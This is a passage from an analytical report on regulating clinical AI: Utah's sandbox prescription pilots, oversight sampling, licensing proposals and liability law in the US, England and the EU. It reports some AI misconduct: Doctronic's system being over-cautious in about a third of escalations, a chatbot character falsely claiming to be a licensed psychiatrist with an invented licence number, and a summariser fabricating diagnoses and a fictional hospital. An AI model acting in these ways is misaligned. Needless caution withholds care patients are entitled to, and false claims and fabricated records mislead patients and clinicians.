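| Device clearance or certificate | A device regulator or, in Europe, a notified body | Selling a product for a declared purpose |
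| Professional licence | A state licensing authority | One person's practice of a profession |
| Agreement in Utah's regulatory sandbox | The state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field | One company's trial of one task, for up to 12 months at a time |

### Why diagnosing and prescribing require a licence

Patients can rarely judge a prescription, and a bad one can harm them before anyone notices. States therefore require clinicians to complete years of training and pass examinations before they practise, and can discipline them afterwards. A physician's licence covers a wide range of work, partly because she has to recognise when a request only seems routine.

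Prescription refills are a good test of this reasoning because they look like paperwork. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in a letter to the state that every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Suppose the woman with the three-week cough requests a refill of the blood-pressure tablet that is causing it. A clinician who asks about side effects may hear about the cough and change the drug, but if nobody asks, she may get another 90 days of tablets and keep coughing.

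Licensing restricts who may decide on a refill, but doesn't ensure that anyone considers the individual patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue, with little review of each patient. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

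### How Utah suspends its rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that wants to test an AI product can ask the office for "regulatory mitigation", which means the state adjusts or sets aside a rule for the trial. For clinical work, the Division of Professional Licensing usually has to sign the agreement too. The legislature requires each agreement to specify the limits of the trial, the safeguards and the relief the company receives. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a company can ask for two extensions of 12 months each, after which the ordinary rules apply again.

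In a "sandbox" programme, real patients take the medicines. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* notes that some American programmes called sandboxes actually offer regulatory relief. In the British AI Airlock, by contrast, companies test devices under the existing rules.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rejects this description in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which states that an agreement neither licenses AI companies to practise a profession nor endorses their products. The office is right about the law. But this also means a clinic can't cite a Utah agreement as proof that an authority has approved its tool, because the agreement permits the trial that is supposed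 to produce the evidence. The fourth premise of the argument for supervised use requires proof of approval.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a health chatbot company, signed its agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in January 2026. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The software compares the label with her record in Surescripts, a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician.

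The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, set out three phases. Physicians would review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

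The state also promised not to enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose name appears on these renewals, if she relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. The licensing standards for the responsible professionals still exist, but this promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that they are "untouched".

**The dispute with the medical board.** The licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter of 20 April 2026, which asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't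 address the board's worry about the later phases, in which the patient may have the medicine before a physician sees the case.

Surescripts shows the software which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed. A full medical record may also contain blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office concedes in its memo that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. It nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, but not require either. A strict requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who may need the service most. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah's adults have no regular doctor.

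The office reasoned partly that Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems too generous a description. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the same memo lists a kidney test as relevant to people who take it. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memo proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file after the first months.

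The state has since tightened the terms by removing two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can enter the second phase. Under the original terms, blood thinners could have entered that phase after 250 patients had renewed only allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs.

**Early results.** The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants companies to publish which phase they have reached and when they advanced, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, but clinical results are scarce. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives Doctronic's early findings without numbers. It reports that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that the system was generally too cautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks.

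A Hungarian news article, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), reports that the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the AI recommended gathering more information, such as a blood test. Physicians considered this caution justified in 69% of these cases and excessive in 31%. The figures are second-hand, come from a limited number of cases and rely on reports by participating physicians.

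If these figures are roughly right, the AI would recommend renewing 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a physician would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. These are the cases that matter most once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. Many may be harmless differences of opinion, as the slides suggest, but the state has not published the case-by-case analysis that would show how many were dangerous.

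Doctronic also cites its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study, which two of the company's leaders helped write, tested diagnosis and treatment planning rather than prescription renewals. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that an independent cybersecurity review found vulnerabilities in Doctronic's chatbot.

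### Legion Health and the pilots of October 2026

In March 2026 Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. It can't renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs such as benzodiazepines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists "hard stops" that require the chatbot to hand over to a clinician immediately, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request for a human. The AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. On Origo's figures, Doctronic would not meet the first threshold. The proposal attached to Doctronic's agreement lists physicians' agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum percentage.

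Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes their terms. August AI will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's list has about 148 drugs and that it will start with the less risky ones. In the other two pilots, the AI will assess new problems and propose treatments.

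| Company | What the AI may do | Review at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | A physician reviews every renewal before release |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | A physician reviews every renewal before release |
| August AI | Renew about 148 medicines for chronic conditions | A licensed prescriber reviews every renewal before release |
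| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and draft pelvic-floor exercises | Physical therapists review the plans |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild or moderate acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and gels | Two physicians review every prescription before release |

### Nolla Health's three phases

Patients using Nolla's app photograph their face from five angles and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne, then picks a treatment from a short list of medicines applied to the skin. It can't prescribe tablets. Fixed rules exclude minors, people with severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

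In the first phase, two Utah physicians independently review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that this phase covers 100 patients. In the second phase, which covers the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews all of them weekly. In the last phase, physicians review at least 10% each month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, citing Nolla's medical adviser, reports about 500 patients for the second phase.

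Nolla can advance only with the state's approval. The physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any hard stops. The company must also report any serious adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance.

The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met with the medical board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Using two reviewers is also an improvement, because it shows how often physicians disagree about the same patient. If they differ in 8% of cases, a 5% rate of disagreement with the AI is little cause for concern.

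If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. If passing requires at least 95 agreements, an AI with a long-run rate of 90% still has about a 6% chance of passing, while one with a rate of exactly 95% has about a 38% chance of failing. Legion's test is stricter and uses more cases, but 246 agreements in 250 cases are still compatible with a long-run rate as low as about 96%.

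The percentage also counts a trivial disagreement about the strength of a cream the same as a prescription that might hurt someone, so an AI could pass with five such prescriptions. The rule on hard stops is supposed to prevent that, but it tests the AI only on patients who should trigger one. If the first 100 patients include 20 who should, and the AI stops for all of them, it could still miss up to about one in seven such patients in the long run. And if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, neither the AI nor the physicians reading the same answers will know that the AI should have stopped.

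Suppose five of a month's prescriptions in Doctronic's last phase are dangerous. If physicians review a random 10% of that month's prescriptions, the chance that they miss all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they review 5%, the minimum for that phase, the chance is about 77%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five, they would have to review about 45%. These figures assume that physicians recognise every dangerous prescription they review.

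Sampling is more likely to catch a fault that persists. If the AI issues five dangerous prescriptions every month, the chance that a 10% sample has missed them all falls to about 21% after three months, but by then 15 patients have received one. A state might reasonably accept that delay for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it shouldn't for blood thinners.

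### Whether oversight should shrink as evidence grows

Utah argues for reducing review partly because it has too few clinicians. All but five of its counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and a service that needs a physician to approve every refill still takes up physicians' time. If reviewers almost always agree with the AI, each extra review prevents less harm, and physicians could do more good by treating the patients the AI escalates. Trainee doctors gain independence in a similar way, by showing their supervisors that they can be trusted with a task.

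Defenders also argue that many patients have no physician for AI to replace. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for an AI health company, argues in the Los Angeles Times that Americans are often choosing between AI and no care. The office's memo cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier refills could prevent some of those deaths, but the estimate includes people who forget their tablets, can't afford them or dislike the side effects, so it doesn't measure the benefit of Doctronic's service.

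The argument is sound in principle, but it needs evidence about patient outcomes, and Utah's benchmarks mostly measure agreement with physicians. Doctronic has to report harm from a renewal only if it learns of it. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this with a refill and so never tell the company. Pharmacy and hospital records could reveal such cases, and the outside evaluators Utah is recruiting would be well placed to examine those records.

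The evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Doctronic's proposal describes continuous updates but has no rule for repeating the first phase after a major update. If the company replaces the underlying model when physicians are reviewing only a sample of cases, most patients will depend on a version that physicians have never checked case by case.

Reviewing a fixed percentage of cases is a crude way to reduce oversight. A service could have physicians review every blood thinner renewal but only one in 20 renewals of allergy tablets, and return to full review for a few hundred cases each time the AI model changes. Utah has moved in this direction by letting groups of medicines advance separately toward less oversight.

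### California and Pennsylvania

California's Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed in 2026, bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions, according to Holland & Knight. The law also requires licensed providers to exercise independent professional judgement when AI advice informs a patient's care. Nolla's first phase might comply, since physicians approve every prescription in advance. The second phase almost certainly wouldn't, because the AI issues the prescription and a physician sees it up to a week later.

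It is hard to tell whether a physician who approved a draft exercised independent judgement, which weakens any rule that requires it. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, every faulty draft that physicians sent unedited had a licensed physician's approval. California's law forbids arrangements where no clinician decides, but showing that clinicians are deciding will require records of how long they spend reviewing and how often they change the AI's advice.

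On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint under existing state law against Character Technologies, whose users talk to invented characters. According to the complaint, a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to carry out psychiatric assessments. The company replies that its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. Holland & Knight describes the complaint as the first action by a state medical board that accuses a chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation.

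Device law depends on a product's declared purpose, which for Character Technologies is entertainment. If the board wins, states would have a way around that limit. Many licensing laws apply to anyone who claims to be a doctor or offers a diagnosis, so a board can act on what the chatbot told its users. But the case would settle little about AMIE and similar pre-visit tools, which don't claim to be physicians. It is harder to decide how licensing laws apply to a tool that truthfully calls itself an AI and then tells a patient what is probably wrong with her.

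### Licensing AI as a provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to go further than Utah. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical commentary by Azra Bihorac, describes version 2.1 of the institute's model act, published on 25 September 2026. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions, which did not pass.

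Under the act, a state would license companies as a new type of health care provider. Their AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. A new company would receive a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what these companies may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

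There is a reasonable case for a deadline, because medical boards consist largely of clinicians, who may lose work to AI, and a board that never decides can block a competitor without giving a reason. But a deadline is risky if missing it means automatic approval. Utah recently asked its medical board for help with about 40 new pilot proposals. If a small office had to judge that many applications in 90 days, some companies could get a licence because nobody had finished reading their evidence. In Utah's sandbox, a company that misses a benchmark stays in its current phase, so delay leaves the physicians' review in place.

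The AMA, the largest association of American physicians, opposes licensing AI as a practitioner. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine by itself would have to be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he doubted it could meet them. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that he has also warned of a slippery slope from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. Utah did move from renewals to first prescriptions within ten months, but more cautiously than Whyte feared, choosing low-risk drugs for that step and setting stricter terms than it had first given Doctronic.

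The AMA's formal position is more permissive than these remarks suggest. In a framework published on 13 October 2026, it accepts that AI may take on clinical functions if evidence supports granting that authority and the AI's performance continues to justify it. A footnote defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". Under this approach, a state could authorise software to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, but the company would have to apply again before the software could diagnose a cough.

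The AMA has an interest in protecting physicians' work, and the Cicero Institute has an interest in opening that work to companies, but the narrower permission fits the evidence better. Medical training gives some assurance that a physician who handles one problem well will recognise when another is beyond her. An AI's good record with refills gives much less assurance about its diagnoses, since ChatGPT Health recognised stroke every time but rated most asthma attacks in the same test as less urgent than they were.

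Utah's slides for the medical board list "physician licensure" among several long-term models for regulating AI. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing agency would keep the power to enforce its rules. Unlike suspending a physician's licence, suspending the software's could stop it everywhere at once. That matters because a faulty update can affect every patient in the state on the same day, but clinics would still need enough staff to take over the software's patients.

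## Who answers when the AI's work harms a patient

A state can suspend a company's permission to run its software, but this doesn't help patients the software has already harmed. The fifth premise of the argument for supervised use requires that someone who can prevent harm answer for it. Whether anyone does depends on negligence and product law, the contracts between clinics and software companies, and insurance.

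Suppose the woman with the three-week cough writes in her pre-visit chat that she has twice coughed up blood. A regulator has approved the tool to interview patients and suggest diagnoses to clinicians. The tool's summary leaves out the blood, although the transcript includes it. The clinician reads only the summary, blames the cough on her new blood-pressure tablet, changes the tablet and orders no X-ray. Seven months later, another doctor finds lung cancer, which has spread during the delay.

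### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling the clinician responsible could mean that she caused the harm, is morally to blame, must answer to her professional regulator, or owes compensation.

The omission, the clinician's reliance on the summary and a schedule that left no time to read the transcript may all have caused the harm. The software is one of the causes, but the patient can't sue it because English law gives AI no legal personality, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. She has to claim against a person or an organisation.

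Moral blame depends on what people knew and could reasonably have done. A clinician who skipped the transcript to leave early is more to blame than one who skipped it because 12 patients were waiting, even if the harm is the same.

A professional regulator, such as a state medical board or Britain's General Medical Council, decides whether a clinician is fit to practise. It can restrict her licence even if she has harmed nobody, but it doesn't award damages. Patients get compensation through a court or a settlement, and the party that pays may have done nothing wrong. Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care.

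Utah promised not to enforce certain conduct rules against clinicians whose names appear on Doctronic's renewals. That protects them from some discipline, but it doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient.

### What each party knew and could have prevented

Suppose the maker's tests found that one summary in 200 omits a warning symptom, and the maker reports this figure in the manual. The clinic bought the tool to shorten visits and now allows ten minutes for each.

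| Party | What it knew or could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Summaries can be incomplete, and the transcript was available | Read the transcript, or ask the patient about blood |
| Clinic | The omission rate, if anyone read the manual, and how little time clinicians had | Allow time for transcripts, and audit the first few hundred summaries |
| Tool's maker | The omission rate, from its own tests | Search each transcript for warning symptoms and list them above the summary |
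| LLM's developer | Its model sometimes omits facts, but probably nothing about this clinic | Improve the model and disclose its known weaknesses |

The clinician could be faulted for not asking the patient about coughing up blood, as well as for not reading the transcript. Clinicians routinely ask this question when a patient has a lasting cough, and it would have exposed the tool's omission. She has a better excuse if the summary said "no warning signs", because that gave her some reason to think the tool had asked.

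American judges sometimes compare precautions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose one conversation in 200 contains an omission, and one omission in 50 leads to serious harm, with an average loss of $500,000. The probability of serious harm per conversation is then 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is $50. If reading a transcript takes $9 of the clinician's time and catches half of the omissions, it prevents $25 of that loss. If an automatic search for warning symptoms costs the maker 10 cents per conversation and catches 80%, it prevents $40.

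Each precaution is worth taking if the other isn't. But once the maker has added the search, $10 of expected loss remains, and reading the transcript would cost $9 to prevent $5 of it. On these invented figures, clinicians need to read every transcript only because the maker hasn't added a cheap feature. Courts seldom decide medical cases by such arithmetic, but it is a reason to hold the maker liable even when a clinician could have caught the error.

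### Negligence and product claims in the United States

To win a negligence claim against a clinician, the patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and so caused their loss. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances, usually established through expert testimony. Clinicians have had little time to develop a common practice for AI summaries. If most come to rely on summaries alone, an expert could testify that a clinician who did the same followed common practice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard may also come to include AI. A clinician who refused a good tool could then fall below it.

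The clinic usually has to pay for its employee's negligence. In many states, the patient can also claim that the clinic itself was negligent in choosing equipment, training staff or organising care. The ten-minute schedule would be important evidence for that claim. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that some liability should fall on hospital systems that buy and implement AI poorly. He was surprised that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards put so much emphasis on physicians.

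Cohen also thinks developers should bear some liability, though he acknowledges obstacles to suing them. The patient could argue that the tool was defectively designed because a cheap search would have made it safer, or that a figure buried in a manual was an inadequate warning. The developer could reply that software is not a product, though American courts have disagreed about this. It could also argue that it had warned the clinician and that her decision was the real cause of the harm.

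A developer's contract can support that last argument. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But the Alabama case shows that a clinician's check, which is supposed to protect the patient, can also protect the company from the patient's claim.

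### How mock jurors judge clinicians

Court decisions about medical AI are rare, so researchers have asked the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection.

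In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. The figures for cancer were about 79% and 64%. Participants were not significantly more likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem than when the radiologist had worked without AI. Participants who learned that the AI often raised false alarms were more lenient towards a radiologist who had rejected a correct alert.

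Jurors who judge this way give clinicians a reason to follow the AI, because rejecting a warning that turns out to be right looks bad in court. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians often disregarded good alerts, more of that pressure might have helped patients. The same pressure could make automation bias worse when a tool is often wrong.

Neither experiment tested an incomplete summary. The clinician in this case could say that the AI gave no warning, but the patient's lawyer could show the jury the line in which the patient reported the blood. That line would probably hurt the clinician more than a scan with a hard-to-see abnormality would. The participants also judged short written cases alone, without a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors.

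### The law of England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos as its chair, published the final version of its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind courts. It may still influence them, since courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

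The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI harm. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not have foreseen. A developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

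In the cough case, the dispute about the clinician would mainly be over what she should have known. Under national guidance, doctors in England should urgently refer patients aged 40 or over for suspected lung cancer if they cough up blood with no known cause. If she had known about the blood, she would have found it very hard to defend her decision. The court would have to decide whether a competent clinician could rely on the summary without asking further questions or opening the transcript.

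The tool's maker had measured the omission rate, so it could not call the error unforeseeable. The LLM's developer would have a better chance of using that defence successfully. But the taskforce's view on autonomy helps the maker's case, because a clinician had to act before the tool's output affected treatment. It would help less if the tool had refilled her prescription by itself, as Doctronic's may do in its later phases.

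The final statement also says more than the draft about non-delegable duties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An organisation with such a duty remains liable even if it gives the work to a contractor. If a court found that the clinic had a non-delegable duty for this part of her care, the clinic couldn't avoid liability by saying that a software company took the history.

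Even if everyone was careless, the patient must prove that an earlier diagnosis would probably have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay lowered a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance, since he would probably not have survived even without the delay. If an X-ray would have raised this woman's chance of survival from 25% to 45%, her claim might fail for the same reason. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

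Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was negligent. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, reports that Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects doctors in legal disputes, sees a gap in this protection because courts have held that software is not a product under the Act. Phillips does not consider the question entirely settled, and the Law Commission plans to review product liability law.

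According to Phillips, the taskforce said in its draft that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI sold by itself. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report in *New tech old law part 2* that the final version leaves the core conclusions largely unchanged. The company might therefore face strict liability for a summary program inside a bedside monitor but not for the same program in a web browser. This is hard to justify because the patient suffers the same harm either way.

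### The European Union's new directive

The EU has removed most of that uncertainty. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly makes software a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, and the older rules still apply to earlier ones. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under the directive.

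The patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. This would help her because the company may be the only one that knows why its software dropped the line about blood.

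She could still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the maker could argue that nobody expects a summary to include everything, especially if the instructions told clinicians to read the transcript. She could answer that a medical summary must above all preserve warning symptoms. If she wins, the clinician's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes her, though national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the clinic. The LLM's developer can also be liable if its model was a defective component.

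The directive does not cover a clinic's negligence, which remains a matter for national law. Records will matter for both kinds of claim. Once the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, clinics must keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Doctors found this woman's cancer after seven months, so a clinic that kept the logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence of how the software produced its summary, although the transcript might survive in her medical record.

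### The clinician as a liability sink

In a paper published in June 2026, Medical Protection argued that clinicians could become the "liability sink" for AI, meaning the party that ends up with the claims for harm that others helped to cause. Its argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Clinicians have little control over an AI system and may not understand how it reaches its output.
2. They can face a negligence claim if they reject good advice, and also if they follow bad advice.
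3. Patients have trouble claiming against the maker, because product liability law may not cover software.
4. Those who can't control a risk shouldn't carry most of the liability for it.

The conclusion is that the law needs reform so that makers bear more of the liability.

The first premise is true of the software's inner workings, but a clinician can catch some errors without understanding how the software works. In the cough case, she only needed to open the transcript or ask a routine question. The premise is stronger when the tool never asks about blood but still reports "no warning signs".

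The second describes a risk that clinicians already face when they take advice from a colleague or a laboratory. Negligence law makes them liable only for unreasonable choices, not for every choice that turns out badly. The risk is greater with AI because nobody yet knows what courts will consider reasonable. Phillips points out that doctors, NHS trusts and manufacturers lack a body of decided cases to guide them.

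The third applies better in England than in the EU, where the new directive will weaken it considerably. Even in England, a patient can sue the maker for negligence, but she would have to prove what went wrong inside a company that may be abroad or insolvent.

In the NHS, liability often falls on an institution. State-backed schemes pay negligence claims arising from hospital doctors' NHS work and, since 2019, from that of general practitioners in England. These doctors rarely pay damages themselves, but their regulator can still investigate them. Medical Protection also has an interest in the outcome because it supports doctors who face claims and complaints.

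The idea predates the current tools. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. She writes about blame, whereas Medical Protection's argument is mainly about legal claims, so a clinician could escape one and not the other.

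### The false diabetes record

A case in London shows how people can assign blame after an AI error. Fortune reported in July 2025 that a man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. A nurse found the reason in his record at a routine blood test the day after he was invited.

An AI tool called Annie, from the company Anima Health, summarised a man's hospital visit for tonsillitis. The summary instead listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and their doses. It named the hospital as "Health Hospital", on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

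An NHS representative told Fortune that the practice made limited use of supervised AI and that this was "a one-off case of human error". A staff member who summarises records noticed mistakes in the draft and began to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version.

The explanation is accurate about the last step. The member of staff noticed the errors, which was the difficult part, and then made a filing mistake that anyone could make. But the software had invented the diagnoses, and the record system accepted a hospital that doesn't exist. Anima could have checked hospital names against a list, and the practice could have set up its system to stop staff from filing an uncorrected draft. If the practice treats the case only as human error, it will remind staff to be careful and may not make either change.

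The man came to little harm because he and the nurse looked at the record the next day. He would probably have had little to claim in damages, so the case is more about who was to blame than about compensation. If a doctor had prescribed diabetes medicine because of the false entry, the same filing mistake could have led to a large claim.

### Why a clinician who signs should answer

Defenders of the usual rule say a clinician who signs off on a decision must answer for it. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes panellist Curtis as saying physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and should know exactly what the tools can and can't do.

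This rule has advantages for patients. They know who treated them and can complain to that person's regulator, but may never learn which company built the model. Clinicians can also examine a patient and ask further questions, which the software's maker can't do. Liability gives clinicians a reason to read the AI's work before they sign it.

But the threat of a lawsuit can prevent only some errors, since most physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed each of the planted ones. A clinician should answer for errors she could have found with the time and information she had. The clinic should answer for giving her too little time, and the AI's maker for errors it could have prevented more easily than the clinician or the clinic. In the cough case all three would owe something, and the clinician's share would be larger if the clinic had given her 20 minutes instead of ten.

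### The AMA's framework and the call for a shield

The AMA reached a similar position in its framework of 13 October 2026. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that health care providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework isn't binding, and its criteria can point to different parties. The clinician had authority over the treatment, the clinic controlled the schedule, and the maker knew the most about omissions, so a court ruling or a contract would still have to determine how much each should pay.

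On 29 October the AMA followed this with a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

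Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If a court orders the clinic and the tool's maker to pay the patient $500,000 each, a clinic that has agreed to indemnify the maker may have to pay the whole $1 million. The maker then has less reason to fix the summary, even though the court found it half responsible.

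In November the AMA went further and called for new laws to protect physicians. Bettelheim reports that it wants protection for physicians who use an AI product as intended if the product injures a patient. It also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted the policy on 9 November, and it would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice.

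The shield's effect depends on what "as intended" means. If it requires the physician to open the transcript and ask about warning symptoms, she would rarely be negligent anyway, and the shield would mostly spare her the cost and worry of a lawsuit. But if it allows her to sign a summary without checking it, the shield would protect the clinician in the cough case and remove one of her reasons to check. Legally protecting physicians who reject advice raises the same difficulty, because some of the rejected advice will be good. A narrower law could protect physicians who record what they checked and why they accepted or rejected the advice.

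The AMA has a better case when clinicians are required to use the tool. A clinician who can't refuse the tool or change the schedule has little control over the risk, and her employer has much more. *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, in Nashville Medical News, quotes an earlier AMA policy that would assign "all applicable liability" to whoever makes the use of AI mandatory. That seems too broad, since a physician who ignored a clear warning in the transcript would still have been careless.

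### Health systems, AI companies and insurance

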